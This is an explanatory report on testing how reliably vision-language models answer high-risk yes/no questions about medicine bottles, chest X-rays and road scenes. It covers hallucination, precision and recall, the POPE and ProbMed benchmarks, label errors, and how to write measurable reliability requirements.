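# Evaluating the reliability of vision-language models on high-risk questions

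## Vision-language models and questions where a wrong answer does harm

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. For example, someone might show it a photograph of a kitchen and ask whether the stove is on. Researchers call this task visual question answering (VQA). Most such questions carry little risk, such as asking what breed a dog is. A high-risk question is one where acting on a wrong answer can lead to serious harm. The stove question may be high-risk, since a wrong answer could lead someone to leave a burner on.

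### How the model produces an answer

Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, describe the usual design as having three parts. An image encoder converts the picture into vectors, lists of numbers that record what it detects in the pixels. A connecting layer converts those vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then takes the converted picture and the question and writes the answer a piece of a word at a time, each piece a likely continuation of everything before it.

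Training also goes in steps. Developers first train the image encoder and the language model apart, one on images and the other on text. They then train the joined system on image-text pairs until it can write a sensible caption for a picture. Last comes a round of instructions, meaning pictures with questions or requests and good replies to them, which teaches the system to answer what the user asked. Many developers shorten the first step by taking a ready-made encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on pairs of images and texts from the web. Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, name LLaVA, an open VLM that turns up in much of the research, as one system with a CLIP encoder inside. (They also call CLIP itself a vision-language model. It matches pictures with texts and writes no answers, so it falls outside the narrower meaning given above.)

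A model with this design can answer without relying on the picture. Its language model was trained on a great deal of text about what kitchens, lungs and streets usually contain, and it can complete a sentence about a picture from that alone. If the image vectors carry a weak signal, or the question makes one answer likely, patterns learned from text can override the image. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hydra*, give the example of a blue apple that a model describes as red. They also attribute errors to objects that tend to appear together in training data. For example, a laptop and a keyboard in the picture make the model likely to report a mouse, even if there is none on the desk.

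The result is a hallucination, a statement about the image that the image does not support. It can concern an object, an attribute such as colour or number, or the position of one thing relative to another. Li and colleagues measured only object hallucinations. They asked five models for short captions of everyday photographs and found at least one absent object in 32.7% of LLaVA's captions, against 3.7% of InstructBLIP's. These models date from 2023, so the rates are out of date.

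The underlying problem persists in newer models. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models about images that they had deliberately left out. GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the other models tested described details of the missing image, with no sign of doubt, more than 60% of the time on average. Newer versions sometimes did this more than the ones they replaced, so there is little reason to assume that the next release will fix it. The paper distinguishes this "mirage" from hallucination because the model invents the whole input, not just a detail of it. The distinction may not matter much to a user whose upload fails and who gets an answer anyway.

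The details the models made up included car licence plates and expiry dates. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, though none of the images existed. Replies that named a disease outnumbered those that found nothing wrong or gave no diagnosis.

It is harder to detect that a model is not relying on the image when it has actually been given one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that the output alone is not enough to tell whether the model used the image or regularities in text and data. Asking the model to point at its evidence doesn't settle this either. The New Indian Express article *What AI sees in an X-ray may not be what doctors see* covers a study of four VLMs whose heatmaps mark where the disease is supposed to be on a chest X-ray. The models located the disease less well when the researchers withheld the diagnosis,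 and the principal investigator suspects that they may diagnose first and then place the heatmap to match.

### Where people use these models

By autumn 2026 the clearest everyday uses of vision-language models were in helping blind people and in radiology. *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that on 1 October Google launched Guided Vision, a feature of its Gemini Live phone assistant that describes what the camera sees, reads tiny labels and takes follow-up questions. Be My AI, an older app feature, answers blind users' questions about their photographs. In radiology the models draft reports that a doctor then checks. According to Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Mosaic Reporting Passes 100,000 Daily Radiology Reports*, models from the company's laboratory Cognita had drafted reports for nearly 8 million exams by 22 October. These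 models are still investigational, and radiologists use them under a research protocol. SimonMed (2026), a chain of American imaging centres, is testing a model that writes chest X-ray reports. The radiology claims come from press releases and warrant the usual caution.

The use of vision-language models in cars is at an earlier stage. Sharma (2026), in *Google just showed off Gemini's next big leap for cars*, describes a July demonstration in which Gemini used a Volvo's front camera to answer questions about the world outside. The demonstration was an experiment, and the car had not yet shipped.

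### What a wrong answer does in three settings

A blind woman with two similar bottles in her cupboard might hold one up to her phone and ask a vision-language model, "Is this the warfarin?" She cannot check the answer by looking at the label. Warfarin is a blood thinner, and missing it is dangerous. If the model wrongly answers "yes", she takes some other drug instead. If it wrongly answers "no", she puts the right bottle back and either skips the dose or tries the other bottle. If it refuses to answer, she loses time and some independence because she has to find a neighbour or a sighted volunteer.

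Google's warnings about Guided Vision don't fit this case well. Digital Trends' *Guided Vision brings Gemini real-time visual assistance for accessibility* reports that the feature is not a medical device or a mobility aid and that users should not rely on it to detect obstacles. Yet Punto Informatico's *Gemini legge le scritte piccole grazie a Guided Vision, cos'è* opens with the example of medicine instructions in tiny print and ends by saying that the feature can read a package leaflet without trouble. Neither article gives an error rate for reading labels.

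A correct answer can also come too late to help. Robinson (2026), in *App's AI 'Eyes' for Blind Users Fall Short*, reports on a University of Maryland study in which 11 blind people used Be My AI in daily life for ten days. One participant asked whether his sausages were brown yet and had to photograph the pan about four times before they were done. Across 418 exchanges, the replies were more than ten times as long as the questions, and users had to listen to all of it. One researcher warned that having to sort out what matters can create safety concerns in urgent situations.

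A clinician might ask, "Does this chest X-ray show pneumonia?" A wrong "yes" leads to antibiotics the patient doesn't need, and perhaps ends the search for the real cause of the cough. A wrong "no" can leave a treatable and sometimes fatal infection untreated. If the model refuses, the clinician reads the film herself, as she would have without the model. One refusal takes up little of her time, but refusals throughout the day take up a lot.

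McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues (2026), in *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?*, tested four small open models on nearly this question, using 50 X-rays with pneumonia and 50 without. MedGemma, Google's medical version of its open model Gemma, answered 72 correctly and 27 wrongly and refused once. Plain Gemma answered 15 correctly, got one wrong and refused the other 84. MedGemma is more useful, but whether it is safer depends on who checks for its mistakes. In Mosaic's arrangement, a radiologist reviews and signs every draft, which protects the patient as long as the radiologist studies the X-ray and doesn't just approve the text.

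For a driver-assistance system, the question might be "Is there a cyclist in the lane ahead?" The car may hit the cyclist after a wrong "no", while a wrong "yes" makes it brake hard for no reason, and the driver behind may not stop in time. There is no time for a second opinion, so a refusal to answer is safe only if the designers have decided beforehand what the car does next, such as slowing down or handing control back to a driver who may not be ready. Li and colleagues already cited autonomous driving in 2023 as a reason to measure hallucination. The model has a much less demanding task in Google's Volvo demonstration, where Gemini gets access to the camera only after someone invokes it, and its task is to answer a person's questions.

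Whether a mistaken "yes" or a mistaken "no" is the dangerous error depends on how the question is worded. If the woman with the two bottles asks "Is this the right bottle?", a mistaken "yes" sends her to the wrong drug, but if she asks "Is this the wrong bottle?", a mistaken "no" does. Anyone reading a test result therefore has to know how the testers worded the question.

### Counting the answers

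The correct answer to a yes/no question is yes or no, and the model can give either, so there are four possible outcomes. Suppose a tester asks the model whether each of ten X-rays shows pneumonia, and four of them do.

| X-rays | True answer | Model's answer | Outcome | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Yes | Yes | True positive (TP) | 3 |
| 4 | Yes | No | False negative (FN) | 1 |
| 5, 6 | No | Yes | False positive (FP) | 2 |
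| 7, 8, 9, 10 | No | No | True negative (TN) | 4 |

"Positive" and "negative" describe the model's answer, and "true" and "false" describe whether that answer was right. A false negative is therefore a wrong "no", which on X-ray 4 means the model missed pneumonia.

The model got seven of the ten right. That figure, its accuracy, hides the kind of mistake it made, so testers usually calculate two more. Precision is the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right:

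precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 3 / (3 + 2) = 0.60

Recall is the share of the true "yes" cases that the model finds:

recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75

Precision is the relevant measure once the model has answered "yes", while recall matters to the patient who has the disease. Medical papers call recall "sensitivity" and pair it with specificity, the share of true "no" cases that the model gets right (here 4 out of 6). SimonMed says that further training on its own patients' X-rays raised its model's sensitivity for lung nodules from 62.6% to 80.8%, with a modest loss of specificity. This means the model missed about 19 of every 100 nodules instead of about 37, but raised more false alarms across its findings.

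The F1 score combines precision and recall in one number. It is their harmonic mean, which is 2 divided by the sum of their reciprocals:

F1 = 2 / (1/precision + 1/recall)

Turned upside down, precision becomes (TP + FP) / TP and recall becomes (TP + FN) / TP. The two fractions share a denominator and add up to (2TP + FP + FN) / TP. Dividing 2 by that sum gives

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

For the ten X-rays this is 6 / (6 + 2 + 1), or about 0.67. The formula leaves out true negatives, which matters when interpreting the score.

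The table has no row for refusals, so McLaughlin and colleagues calculated F1 twice, once over only the answered questions and once counting every refusal as a mistake. On the pneumonia question, Gemma scored 93 out of 100 the first way and 15 the second.

Evaluators also have to establish the true answer for every case, including those in which nothing was flagged. Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency* reports that running the company's models over 237,905 old exams added about 40% more expert-confirmed findings on average. The expert panels reviewed cases in which the AI draft, the original radiologist's report or both had flagged something. A tumour that both the model and the radiologist had missed would not have sent the case to the panel, so the 40% figure does not account for the false negatives they shared.

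### Two meanings of "adversarial"

Testers often want harder questions than a random sample would give, and they call the harder set "adversarial". The word misleads people because in computer security it implies an attacker.

Li and colleagues used "adversarial" to describe awkward questions about ordinary, unaltered photographs. Their test, POPE, asks whether a given object is in the picture. Its adversarial subset asks about absent objects that usually appear alongside what the picture does show, such as a missing mouse next to a laptop. Yu and colleagues, who work on both problems, explicitly tell their readers that this subset involves no attack.

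In the security sense, an attack changes the image. The attacker adds a disturbance too faint for a person to notice, which shifts the encoder's vectors enough that the model describes something else. This takes intent and some technical skill, so a woman photographing her own medicine bottle is unlikely to encounter it, though she is quite likely to have a bottle that looks like another one. From here on, "adversarial subset" means test questions that testers chose because models tend to get them wrong, on images that need not have been tampered with.

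The literature doesn't always separate unaltered photographs that models get wrong from images made or altered to mislead them. Jia and colleagues' "natural adversarial" category includes unaltered photographs that people recognise easily but older image classifiers got wrong, pictures with misleading words pasted over them, and artificial images that the researchers generated to cause errors. It is therefore worth checking what a test set contains before relying on its name.

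Training a model to resist attacks does not necessarily help it with naturally difficult photographs. Jia and colleagues tested versions of CLIP that other researchers had trained to withstand faint disturbances to an image. On the difficult but unaltered photographs, these versions did worse than ordinary CLIP, with an accuracy of about 34%. The experiment tested encoders on sorting pictures into categories, so it is indirect evidence about how a full VLM answers questions. Still, a supplier who reports good results against attacks has not yet shown that the model can answer hard questions about unaltered photographs.

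## Stating what reliability requires for a given use

Testing whether a model is reliable requires first naming the use. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) holds that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions in which the system will work (its operating envelope) and evidence. An average score on a public test supplies some evidence, but it doesn't define failure or describe the operating envelope.

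Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, tested five open models on 6,048 yes/no questions about chest X-rays. The questions covered seven findings, which are abnormalities a radiologist might report. MedGemma had the highest average accuracy, at 70%. On atelectasis, a partial collapse of lung tissue, it found 95% of the cases but also answered "yes" for 68% of the X-rays without it. Two other models, HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL, found none of the 432 cases of pneumothorax, in which air gets between the lung and the chest wall and the lung collapses. Their overall accuracy, 53% and 52%, was barely better than guessing, which was a sign that they were unreliable, but MedGemma's average gave no sign of its false positives on atelectasis.

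### From the use to the requirements

A statement of what reliability requires starts with who asks the question and who acts on the answer. The blind woman with two medicine bottles does both. In a hospital, software may submit the question, a radiologist acts on the answer, and the patient is affected by the result. Identifying these people also determines which images the model will receive and how the questions will be worded, which together make up most of the operating envelope.

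The next step is to list the possible errors. Pan and colleagues adapt an engineering method for this, failure mode and effects analysis, to AI. For each way the system can fail, they record the likely causes, the signs that would reveal the failure, and the controls that would limit the damage. Even on a yes/no question, a model can do more than give a wrong "yes" or a wrong "no". It may refuse, answer too late, or change its answer when the user rewords the question. It may also correctly identify a medicine as warfarin but read out the wrong dose.

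The next step is to rate the harm of each error, without averaging the ratings together. A system that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1% would still get a good average, so *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) leaves safety out of its overall reliability score. Three grades, such as minor, serious and severe, are enough to begin with.

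The next step is to ask whether the user can check the answer. The woman with the two bottles can't. Rabanser and colleagues want stricter requirements where nobody reviews the output before it takes effect. In their view, a system that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works on its own. Even when someone does review the output, the text of the answer may give the reviewer little help. Qwen2.5-VL described what a pneumothorax would look like and then denied, without hedging, that there was one. A clinician who reads only that text can't tell this wrong answer from a correct "no".

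The last step is to write one measurable requirement for each error. Each requirement needs a quantity, a set of cases to measure it on, and a limit. "Copes with poor images" has none of these. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) sets such requirements for software that recognises cars in photographs. One is that accuracy must not fall when frost covers the picture, as long as the visual change stays at or below 0.84 on a scale where 0 means no visible damage. That limit marks how far the picture can degrade before people do worse, based on experiments in which about 2,000 people looked at altered images. Applied to X-rays, the same idea means that a model should be able to read an underexposed film if radiologists can, and should decline to answer if they can't.

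### What a requirement can ask for

A requirement for correct answers has to name the finding and limit both missed cases and false alarms. "At least 90% accurate" is too weak, because if one film in ten shows the disease, a model can reach 90% by answering "no" every time.

*Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) describes how a model can be right because certain phrasings almost always go with "yes" in its training data. The answer must therefore also rest on the relevant part of the image. Some of the pneumothorax films that Kale and Bajwa used were taken after treatment, with a chest drain still in view, and MedGemma reported a drain in 54% of the 150 positive films they checked for this. A model that answers "yes" because it recognises the drain can be right about these films but miss a pneumothorax in an untreated patient.

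A model should also give the same answer when a question is reworded. *PSF-Med*, by Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), found that rewording changed the answers of nine models on 3% to 37% of questions, depending on the model. *Knowing or Guessing?* (2025) treats this consistency as essential for reliable diagnosis. Testers need to choose the rewordings carefully. "Collapsed lung" is the everyday name for a pneumothorax, but doctors also use "collapse" for atelectasis, so a model that answers differently when one question says "collapsed lung" and the other says "pneumothorax" may have a good reason.

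Sometimes an image doesn't contain enough information to answer the question. When a patient is standing, the air of a pneumothorax tends to gather at the top of the chest, so an X-ray that cuts off the top of the lungs can't rule one out. The model should reply that the image doesn't settle the question, even if the patient turns out to be healthy. Pan and colleagues count a justified refusal as reliable behaviour.

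This differs from requiring that confidence track correctness, meaning that about 90 of every 100 answers given with 90% confidence are right. Qwen2.5-VL falls far short of that second requirement on pneumothorax, where its confidence averages 97.6% but half its answers are wrong. But a model can meet it on good images and still not lower its confidence when evidence is missing. Ortiz (2026) found in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* that Gemini 2.0 Flash's confidence closely matched its accuracy on questions about videos. When he cut the frames it saw from 18 to 6, its median confidence stayed at 0.9.

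Finally, a model should not perform much worse on one group of cases than on the rest. Suppose two thirds of the patients are men, and a model finds 95% of pneumothoraces in men and 80% in women. Its overall rate of 90% doesn't show the gap. Kale and Bajwa looked for differences by sex and age and found none that remained significant after statistical correction. Their test had a good chance of detecting a gap of about five percentage points, and it covered no other groups.

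### Competing definitions

Researchers who call a model reliable often have only one or two of these requirements in mind. In *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022) call models reliable if they "make highly accurate predictions when they choose to answer". They add that such a model should ideally refuse as little as possible, but treat this as part of effectiveness rather than reliability.

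Others look for answers that stay stable under changes that leave the meaning intact. *Consistent but Dangerous* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) describes this view, which holds that clinicians must be able to trust equivalent questions to produce equivalent answers, but argues against relying on stability alone.

A third meaning, average accuracy on hard cases, is more a habit of test builders than a stated definition. *DARE* (Sterz, Pfeiffer and Vulić, 2025) collects questions that models find difficult, including some that annotators based on mistakes GPT-4 and Gemini had made in describing images. Its default score is the share answered correctly, but it also defines robustness as consistent performance across variations and tests for it separately.

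A model can satisfy any one of these definitions and fail the other two. Imagine 100 chest X-rays, half of them with a pneumothorax.

A very cautious model might answer five of the plainest cases, all correctly, and refuse the other 95. Its answers are perfectly accurate, but it isn't stable, because it refuses those five as well if the user asks about "air around the lung" instead. It never answers on a small pneumothorax, so it scores zero on the hard cases if refusals earn nothing. Similar refusal rates have occurred in tests. When Whitehead and colleagues allowed an error rate of only 1%, models that relied on their own answer probabilities could answer fewer than 7.5% of the questions.

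A model that answers "no" to all 100, however the user words the question, is perfectly stable, but half its answers are wrong and it misses every difficult pneumothorax. Qwen2.5-VL did much the same in Kale and Bajwa's tests, where it never answered "yes" to the 432 positive films under any of four prompts. This failure is harder to notice when most of the true answers are the same. On one set of X-ray questions, Sadanandan and Behzadan found that rewording changed the answers of LLaVA-Rad, a radiology model, only 1.5% of the time. The answers that didn't change with rewording also stayed the same without the image. The model was still right on 83% of the questions, because the true answer to 81% of them was "yes".

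The third model gets 85 of 100 difficult films right with each of two wordings, but none of the films it gets wrong are the same. Its average accuracy is therefore unchanged, even though 30 patients would get a different answer depending on the wording. It also never refuses to answer, so nothing distinguishes its 15 wrong answers from the rest, and a buyer who wants 99% accuracy whenever the model answers would turn it down. The averages in *DARE* also hide sensitivity to how a question is presented. When Sterz and colleagues varied the answer options, worst-case performance fell by up to 33.6% from the standard score.

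Stability is the weakest of the three on its own. Hu and colleagues split it into two requirements, that changes to the image should not reduce accuracy and that they should not change the answers. Both compare the model with its own performance before the changes, so a model that keeps giving the same wrong answers passes both. A stability requirement is therefore useful only in addition to a requirement for correct answers.

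### Where the general accounts agree

Rabanser and colleagues reviewed practices in aviation, nuclear power, car making and other industries where failures kill people, and identified four dimensions of reliability: consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failures, and safety, meaning limited harm. They then tested 15 models released over 24 months on office-style and customer-service tasks. Accuracy rose considerably over that time, but reliability improved only a little.

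Pan and colleagues use the same four dimensions and add two for systems that act or keep a memory, which are whether people can undo a failure and whether they can audit and constrain the system. Both papers conclude that average accuracy can't establish reliability, that severity needs its own measure, and that a system should hand over to a person when it is likely to be wrong. Their agreement is weaker evidence because Pan and colleagues cite Rabanser and colleagues for the dimensions.

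More independent support comes from NIST, the American standards institute, which has drafted a four-stage method for building a test around an organisation's own objectives. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), the draft is meant as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests and was open for comment until 6 October. The method leaves the choice of requirements to the organisation.

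Classical engineering defines reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failure for a set period under set conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition doesn't yet transfer to AI agents, because nobody can list in advance the tasks an agent will meet or agree on what counts as failure. Pan and colleagues build on it anyway. The objection is much stronger for an app that accepts any photograph and any wording than for a model that answers one question about one kind of X-ray in one hospital, where it is weak because the hospital can count its films and define a wrong answer.

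Neither paper covers everything a VLM needs. Rabanser and colleagues place fairness outside their scope, and Pan and colleagues do not include it among their dimensions. Both lists also omit whether an answer is based on the image, though Pan and colleagues come closest by counting a correct answer reached through invalid reasoning as a failure.

### Worked example: "Is there a pneumothorax on this X-ray?"

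In the first use, a hospital's software asks the model this question about every new chest X-ray. A "yes" moves the film to the front of the radiologist's queue. She eventually reads every film, but can't check the model's answer until then. If the model wrongly answers "no", the film waits its turn, or longer if others move ahead of it. An untreated pneumothorax can kill within hours, so the harm ranges from minor to severe depending on the length of the queue. A wrong "yes" delays other patients by a few minutes. A refusal does little harm if the hospital sends those films to the front too.

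In the second use, a patient at home with chest pain uploads his X-ray to a general assistant. He can't read the film himself, and he will act on the answer. A wrong "no" may persuade him to stay at home, which could kill him. A wrong "yes" frightens him and sends him to an emergency department unnecessarily. A refusal that tells him to get medical help does little harm, but one that doesn't might leave him at home. He will ask in his own words, and the picture may be a phone photograph of a screen. The upload may also fail, and Asadi and colleagues showed that models will diagnose images they never received.

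The limits in the table are illustrative. A real hospital or developer would have to set its own and justify them.

| What goes wrong | Sorting a queue | A patient asking alone |
|---|---|---|
| Missed pneumothorax | Sends at least 95% of films with an untreated pneumothorax to the front | Answers "no" for at most 1 in 100 films with an untreated pneumothorax |
| False alarm | Sends at most 10% of other films to the front, including refusals | Answers "yes" for at most 30% of films without one |
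| Answer rests on the wrong thing | Meets both limits above on films with no chest drain | Meets the same condition, and gives no diagnosis if the upload fails |
| Rewording changes the answer | Meets the limits again after any change to the hospital's fixed wording | Gives the same answer in all tested everyday wordings for at least 98% of films |
| Image can't settle the question | Refuses at least 95% of films that radiologists call unreadable | Refuses at least 99% of them and tells the patient to seek care |
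| Misplaced confidence | Is right on 85 to 95 of every 100 answers given with 90% confidence | Is right on at least 99 of every 100 "no" answers given with 99% confidence |
| One group fares worse | Finds at least 90% of cases in each sex, age band and scanner type | Keeps to the 1-in-100 limit in each sex, age band and type of photograph |

The two columns differ most in the rows on errors. The queue needs a low rate of false alarms, because moving a film to the front doesn't help if most of the others move with it. If 20 films in 1,000 show a pneumothorax, a model that meets the limits moves no more than 118 films to the front, including at least 19 of the 20, and the radiologist can read those first. The patient can accept far more false alarms in exchange for fewer wrong reassurances. His column also counts wrong "no" answers instead of cases found, because a refusal to answer is acceptable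 if it sends him to a doctor.

Kale and Bajwa repeated their pneumothorax test on a second set of X-rays, on which radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax, and the results can be compared with the queue's first two rows. Lingshu, a medical model built on Qwen2.5-VL, found 86% of the cases and raised false alarms on 25% of the other X-rays, so it fails both. MedGemma passes on false alarms, with 5%, but it found only 47% of the cases. Qwen2.5-VL and HuatuoGPT-Vision raised no false alarms but found none of the cases.

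For the patient, even Lingshu's 14 misses in every 100 are far over the limit. These models are small, and larger ones may do better. On the original X-rays, the larger version of MedGemma found 57% of the pneumothoraces, compared with 38% for the small one. But a version of Qwen2.5-VL ten times the size still found only 4%.

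## Building adversarial questions about things that are absent

Testing a limit on false alarms requires questions whose true answer is "no", and the result depends heavily on which questions the tester picks. The tester learns very little if a model denies that there is a zebra in a photograph of a kitchen. The tester learns more if the photograph shows an oven and a sink and the model correctly denies that there is a refrigerator, because its training makes "yes" the likely answer. POPE, the 2023 test by Li and colleagues, has rules for finding questions like the one about the refrigerator.

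### How POPE chooses its questions

Before POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), researchers mostly asked models for captions and counted the absent objects they mentioned. These counts changed with the wording of the request. When Li and colleagues asked LLaVA for a brief description instead of a short caption, the share of its replies that mentioned an absent object rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. Counting also required complicated rules for recognising objects in free text. POPE asks yes/no questions, so the tester only has to check whether the reply says yes or no.

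The images come from MSCOCO, a public collection of everyday photographs in which people labelled 80 kinds of object. If a photograph has no label for one of the 80, POPE treats that object as absent. Li and colleagues drew 500 photographs at random from those with several labelled objects and wrote six questions for each, all in the form "Is there a chair in the image?" Three are about objects in the photograph and three are about absent ones, so the correct answer is "yes" for 1,500 questions and "no" for the other 1,500.

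They chose the absent objects in three ways, and each way produces its own subset:

- Random: any three objects that the photograph doesn't contain.
- Popular: the three absent objects that appear in the most photographs across the whole collection.
- Adversarial: the three absent objects that most often appear together with the objects in this photograph.

The photographs and the "yes" questions are the same in all three subsets, so any difference in a model's score comes from the choice of absent objects.

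Suppose a photograph shows an oven, a sink and a cup, and the collection has 10,000 photographs. The counts below are invented.

| Absent object | Photographs with it | Together with an oven | Together with a sink | Together with a cup | Sum of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 5,000 | 60 | 80 | 240 | 380 |
| Car | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 17 | 20 |
| Chair | 950 | 70 | 60 | 170 | 300 |
| Refrigerator | 200 | 110 | 90 | 60 | 260 |
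| Zebra | 160 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Microwave | 150 | 90 | 60 | 40 | 190 |

The random rule might pick the zebra, the car and the microwave. The popular rule uses the first column of numbers and picks the person, the car and the chair. The simplest way to apply the adversarial rule is to add up the three counts for each object, which picks the person, the chair and the refrigerator.

The popular and adversarial choices differ by only one object here, because a very common object appears with almost anything. A tester who wants less overlap could divide each sum by the number of photographs that contain the object. The refrigerator and the microwave would then come first, with about 1.3 each, followed by the chair with 0.32. The person would drop out with 0.08. This correction isn't part of POPE, but it gives questions that depend more on the scene.

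### Why likely objects make harder questions

The adversarial rule is based on which objects models hallucinate. Li and colleagues examined captions by four models from 2023 and found that 42% to 55% of the hallucinated objects were among the ten most frequent in MSCOCO. If the errors had been spread evenly over all 80 objects, the share would have been 12.5%. In photographs with a dining table, 56% to 66% of the hallucinated objects were among the ten that most often appear with dining tables.

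These models had learned to follow instructions mostly from examples based on MSCOCO photographs, so objects common in MSCOCO may not be the ones that mislead a model with different training. A hospital rarely knows what its supplier's model was trained on. Counts of objects in its own images are a reasonable substitute, but they may not predict which objects will mislead the model.

The effect on scores can be large. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, ran 17 open models on all three subsets. These are the results for one of them, InternVL2.5-26B:

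| Subset | True positives | False negatives | False positives | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,402 | 98 | 60 | 94.7% |
| Popular | 1,402 | 98 | 229 | 89.6% |
| Adversarial | 1,402 | 98 | 361 | 85.9% |

The model wrongly reported 4% of the absent objects in the random subset and 24% in the adversarial one. A supplier who quotes a POPE score without naming the subset has therefore left out essential information. The ranking of models also changes between subsets, because models less prone to answering "yes" lose fewer points.

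The first two columns of counts don't change because POPE's rules make only the "no" questions harder. That suits the woman with two medicine bottles, who is in danger if the model confirms a drug that isn't there, but not the driver-assistance system, where the worst error is to miss a cyclist. A test for that system also needs difficult "yes" questions, such as "Is there a cyclist?" for a photograph in which a parked van hides half of the cyclist.

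Li and colleagues also claim that POPE is stable when its questions are reworded. They tried four wordings on LLaVA, and its F1 stayed between 66.67% and 68.65%. This is weak evidence, because LLaVA answered "yes" to more than 95% of the questions in POPE's standard wording, and a model that always answers "yes" has an F1 of 3,000 / (3,000 + 1,500), or 66.67%, in any wording. Their comparison with captions is more convincing, because InstructBLIP answered "no" for 1,303 objects and mentioned none of them when it described the same images, so its short answers matched its descriptions.

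### Absent findings in medical images

Yan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Worse than Random?*, applied the idea to medicine. Their test, ProbMed, has 57,132 yes/no questions about 6,303 X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans of the abdomen, brain, chest and spine. About half the images are chest X-rays. The questions cover the type of scan, the organ, whether anything is abnormal, and which condition the image shows and where.

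ProbMed pairs questions about what an image shows with questions about what it doesn't show. If a chest X-ray shows pneumonia, one question asks about pneumonia and its partner asks about a condition that is absent from the X-ray. The model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. When an image has several findings, the model must confirm all of them and reject every absent finding it is asked about.

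This scoring exposes models that give the same answer to everything. On the condition questions for chest CT scans, LLaVA-v1 answered 48.5% of individual questions correctly, but it got both questions right in only 0.4% of pairs. Random guessing would have given about 50% and 25%, so the model was almost always giving both questions in a pair the same answer.

The results for the leading models of 2024 are now dated. GPT-4o answered 76.3% of individual questions correctly and scored 55.6% under the paired scoring. GPT-4V and Gemini Pro were within about a point of it on both measures. When asked to identify the condition, GPT-4V scored 35.2%, GPT-4o 29.3% and Gemini Pro 27.9%, all below the 35.7% expected from random answers. They did even worse on the position of the finding, where GPT-4o had the best score of the twelve models at 24.1%, still below the 36.5% expected from random answers.

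Most of the drop from individual to paired scores would occur even if a model's errors were independent, because it must answer both questions in a pair correctly. A model that gets 76.3% of individual questions right would then get both right about 58% of the time (0.763 × 0.763), and GPT-4o's paired score of 55.6% is only slightly lower. Yan and colleagues interpret the drop as vulnerability to adversarial questions, but the below-chance scores on conditions and positions are better evidence of a real weakness.

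Newer models still have this problem, as MedGemma's false alarms on atelectasis show. But Kale and Bajwa ran a different test on small open models, so their results can't show how much the best current systems have improved since ProbMed.

ProbMed's invented findings are also easier than the word "adversarial" suggests. Yan and colleagues drew them at random, which is closer to POPE's random rule than to its adversarial one. A hospital could build a harder version by counting which findings its radiologists report together. For example, fluid around the lung often accompanies atelectasis, so films that show the fluid but no atelectasis would make good "no" cases, as would films with a chest drain and no pneumothorax.

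### When the answer key is wrong

All of this assumes that an unlabelled object is absent. Neuhaus and Hein tested the assumption by having two people recheck all 500 POPE photographs and agree on "yes", "no" or "ambiguous" for each question.

| Original label | Subset | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | All three | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| No | Random | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| No | Popular | 2.6% | 4.4% |
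| No | Adversarial | 2.2% | 7.3% |

Most wrong "yes" labels were on things that look like the named object or belong with it. The original annotators had labelled a scooter as a motorcycle, parsley as broccoli, and a mouse and keyboard as a laptop. The wrong "no" labels were mostly for objects that were easy to overlook, such as people behind glass, chairs behind a tennis player or a sliver of carrot in coleslaw. The ambiguous cases depended on definitions, such as whether a teddy bear is a bear.

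Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, dropped the ambiguous questions and rescored the 17 models. In the ranking by mean F1 over the three subsets, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth, while Ovis2-4B rose from third to first and InternVL2.5-78B from twelfth to second.

InternVL2.5-26B fell nine places because it answers "yes" relatively often. Where the label was wrongly "yes", that answer had counted as a true positive, and after the correction it counted as a false positive. On the random subset, its false positives rose from 60 to 111. Models that answer "yes" less often benefited, because some of their apparent misses were correct. The nine-place drop exaggerates the change, since only 1.3 percentage points had separated the top ten models before the correction, but it would still have changed the choice of a buyer who went by rank.

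The table also shows that the "no" labels are much less reliable for likely objects than for random ones, which follows from the rules. For example, annotators might overlook 5% of the objects in 1,000 photographs of kitchens.

Suppose first that the tester asks about an unlikely object, which is in 20 of the photographs. The annotators leave it unlabelled in 981 photographs, including one of those 20, so one of the 981 "no" labels is wrong, or 0.1%.

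For a likely object that is in 400 of the photographs, the same annotators miss 20. They leave it unlabelled in 620, so 20 of the 620 "no" labels are wrong, or 3.2%. The annotators were equally careful both times, yet the error rate is about 30 times higher. In general, if p is the share of such scenes that contain the object and m is the share of present objects that annotators miss, then

share of "no" labels that are wrong = pm / (pm + 1 − p)

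Choosing objects that are likely to be in the scene raises p, and with it the share of wrong labels. The real figures fit this only roughly, because the popular subset has slightly more wrong labels than the adversarial one. This may be because people are the most common object in such photographs and are easy to miss in the background. The adversarial subset has the highest share of wrong and ambiguous labels combined, at 9.5%.

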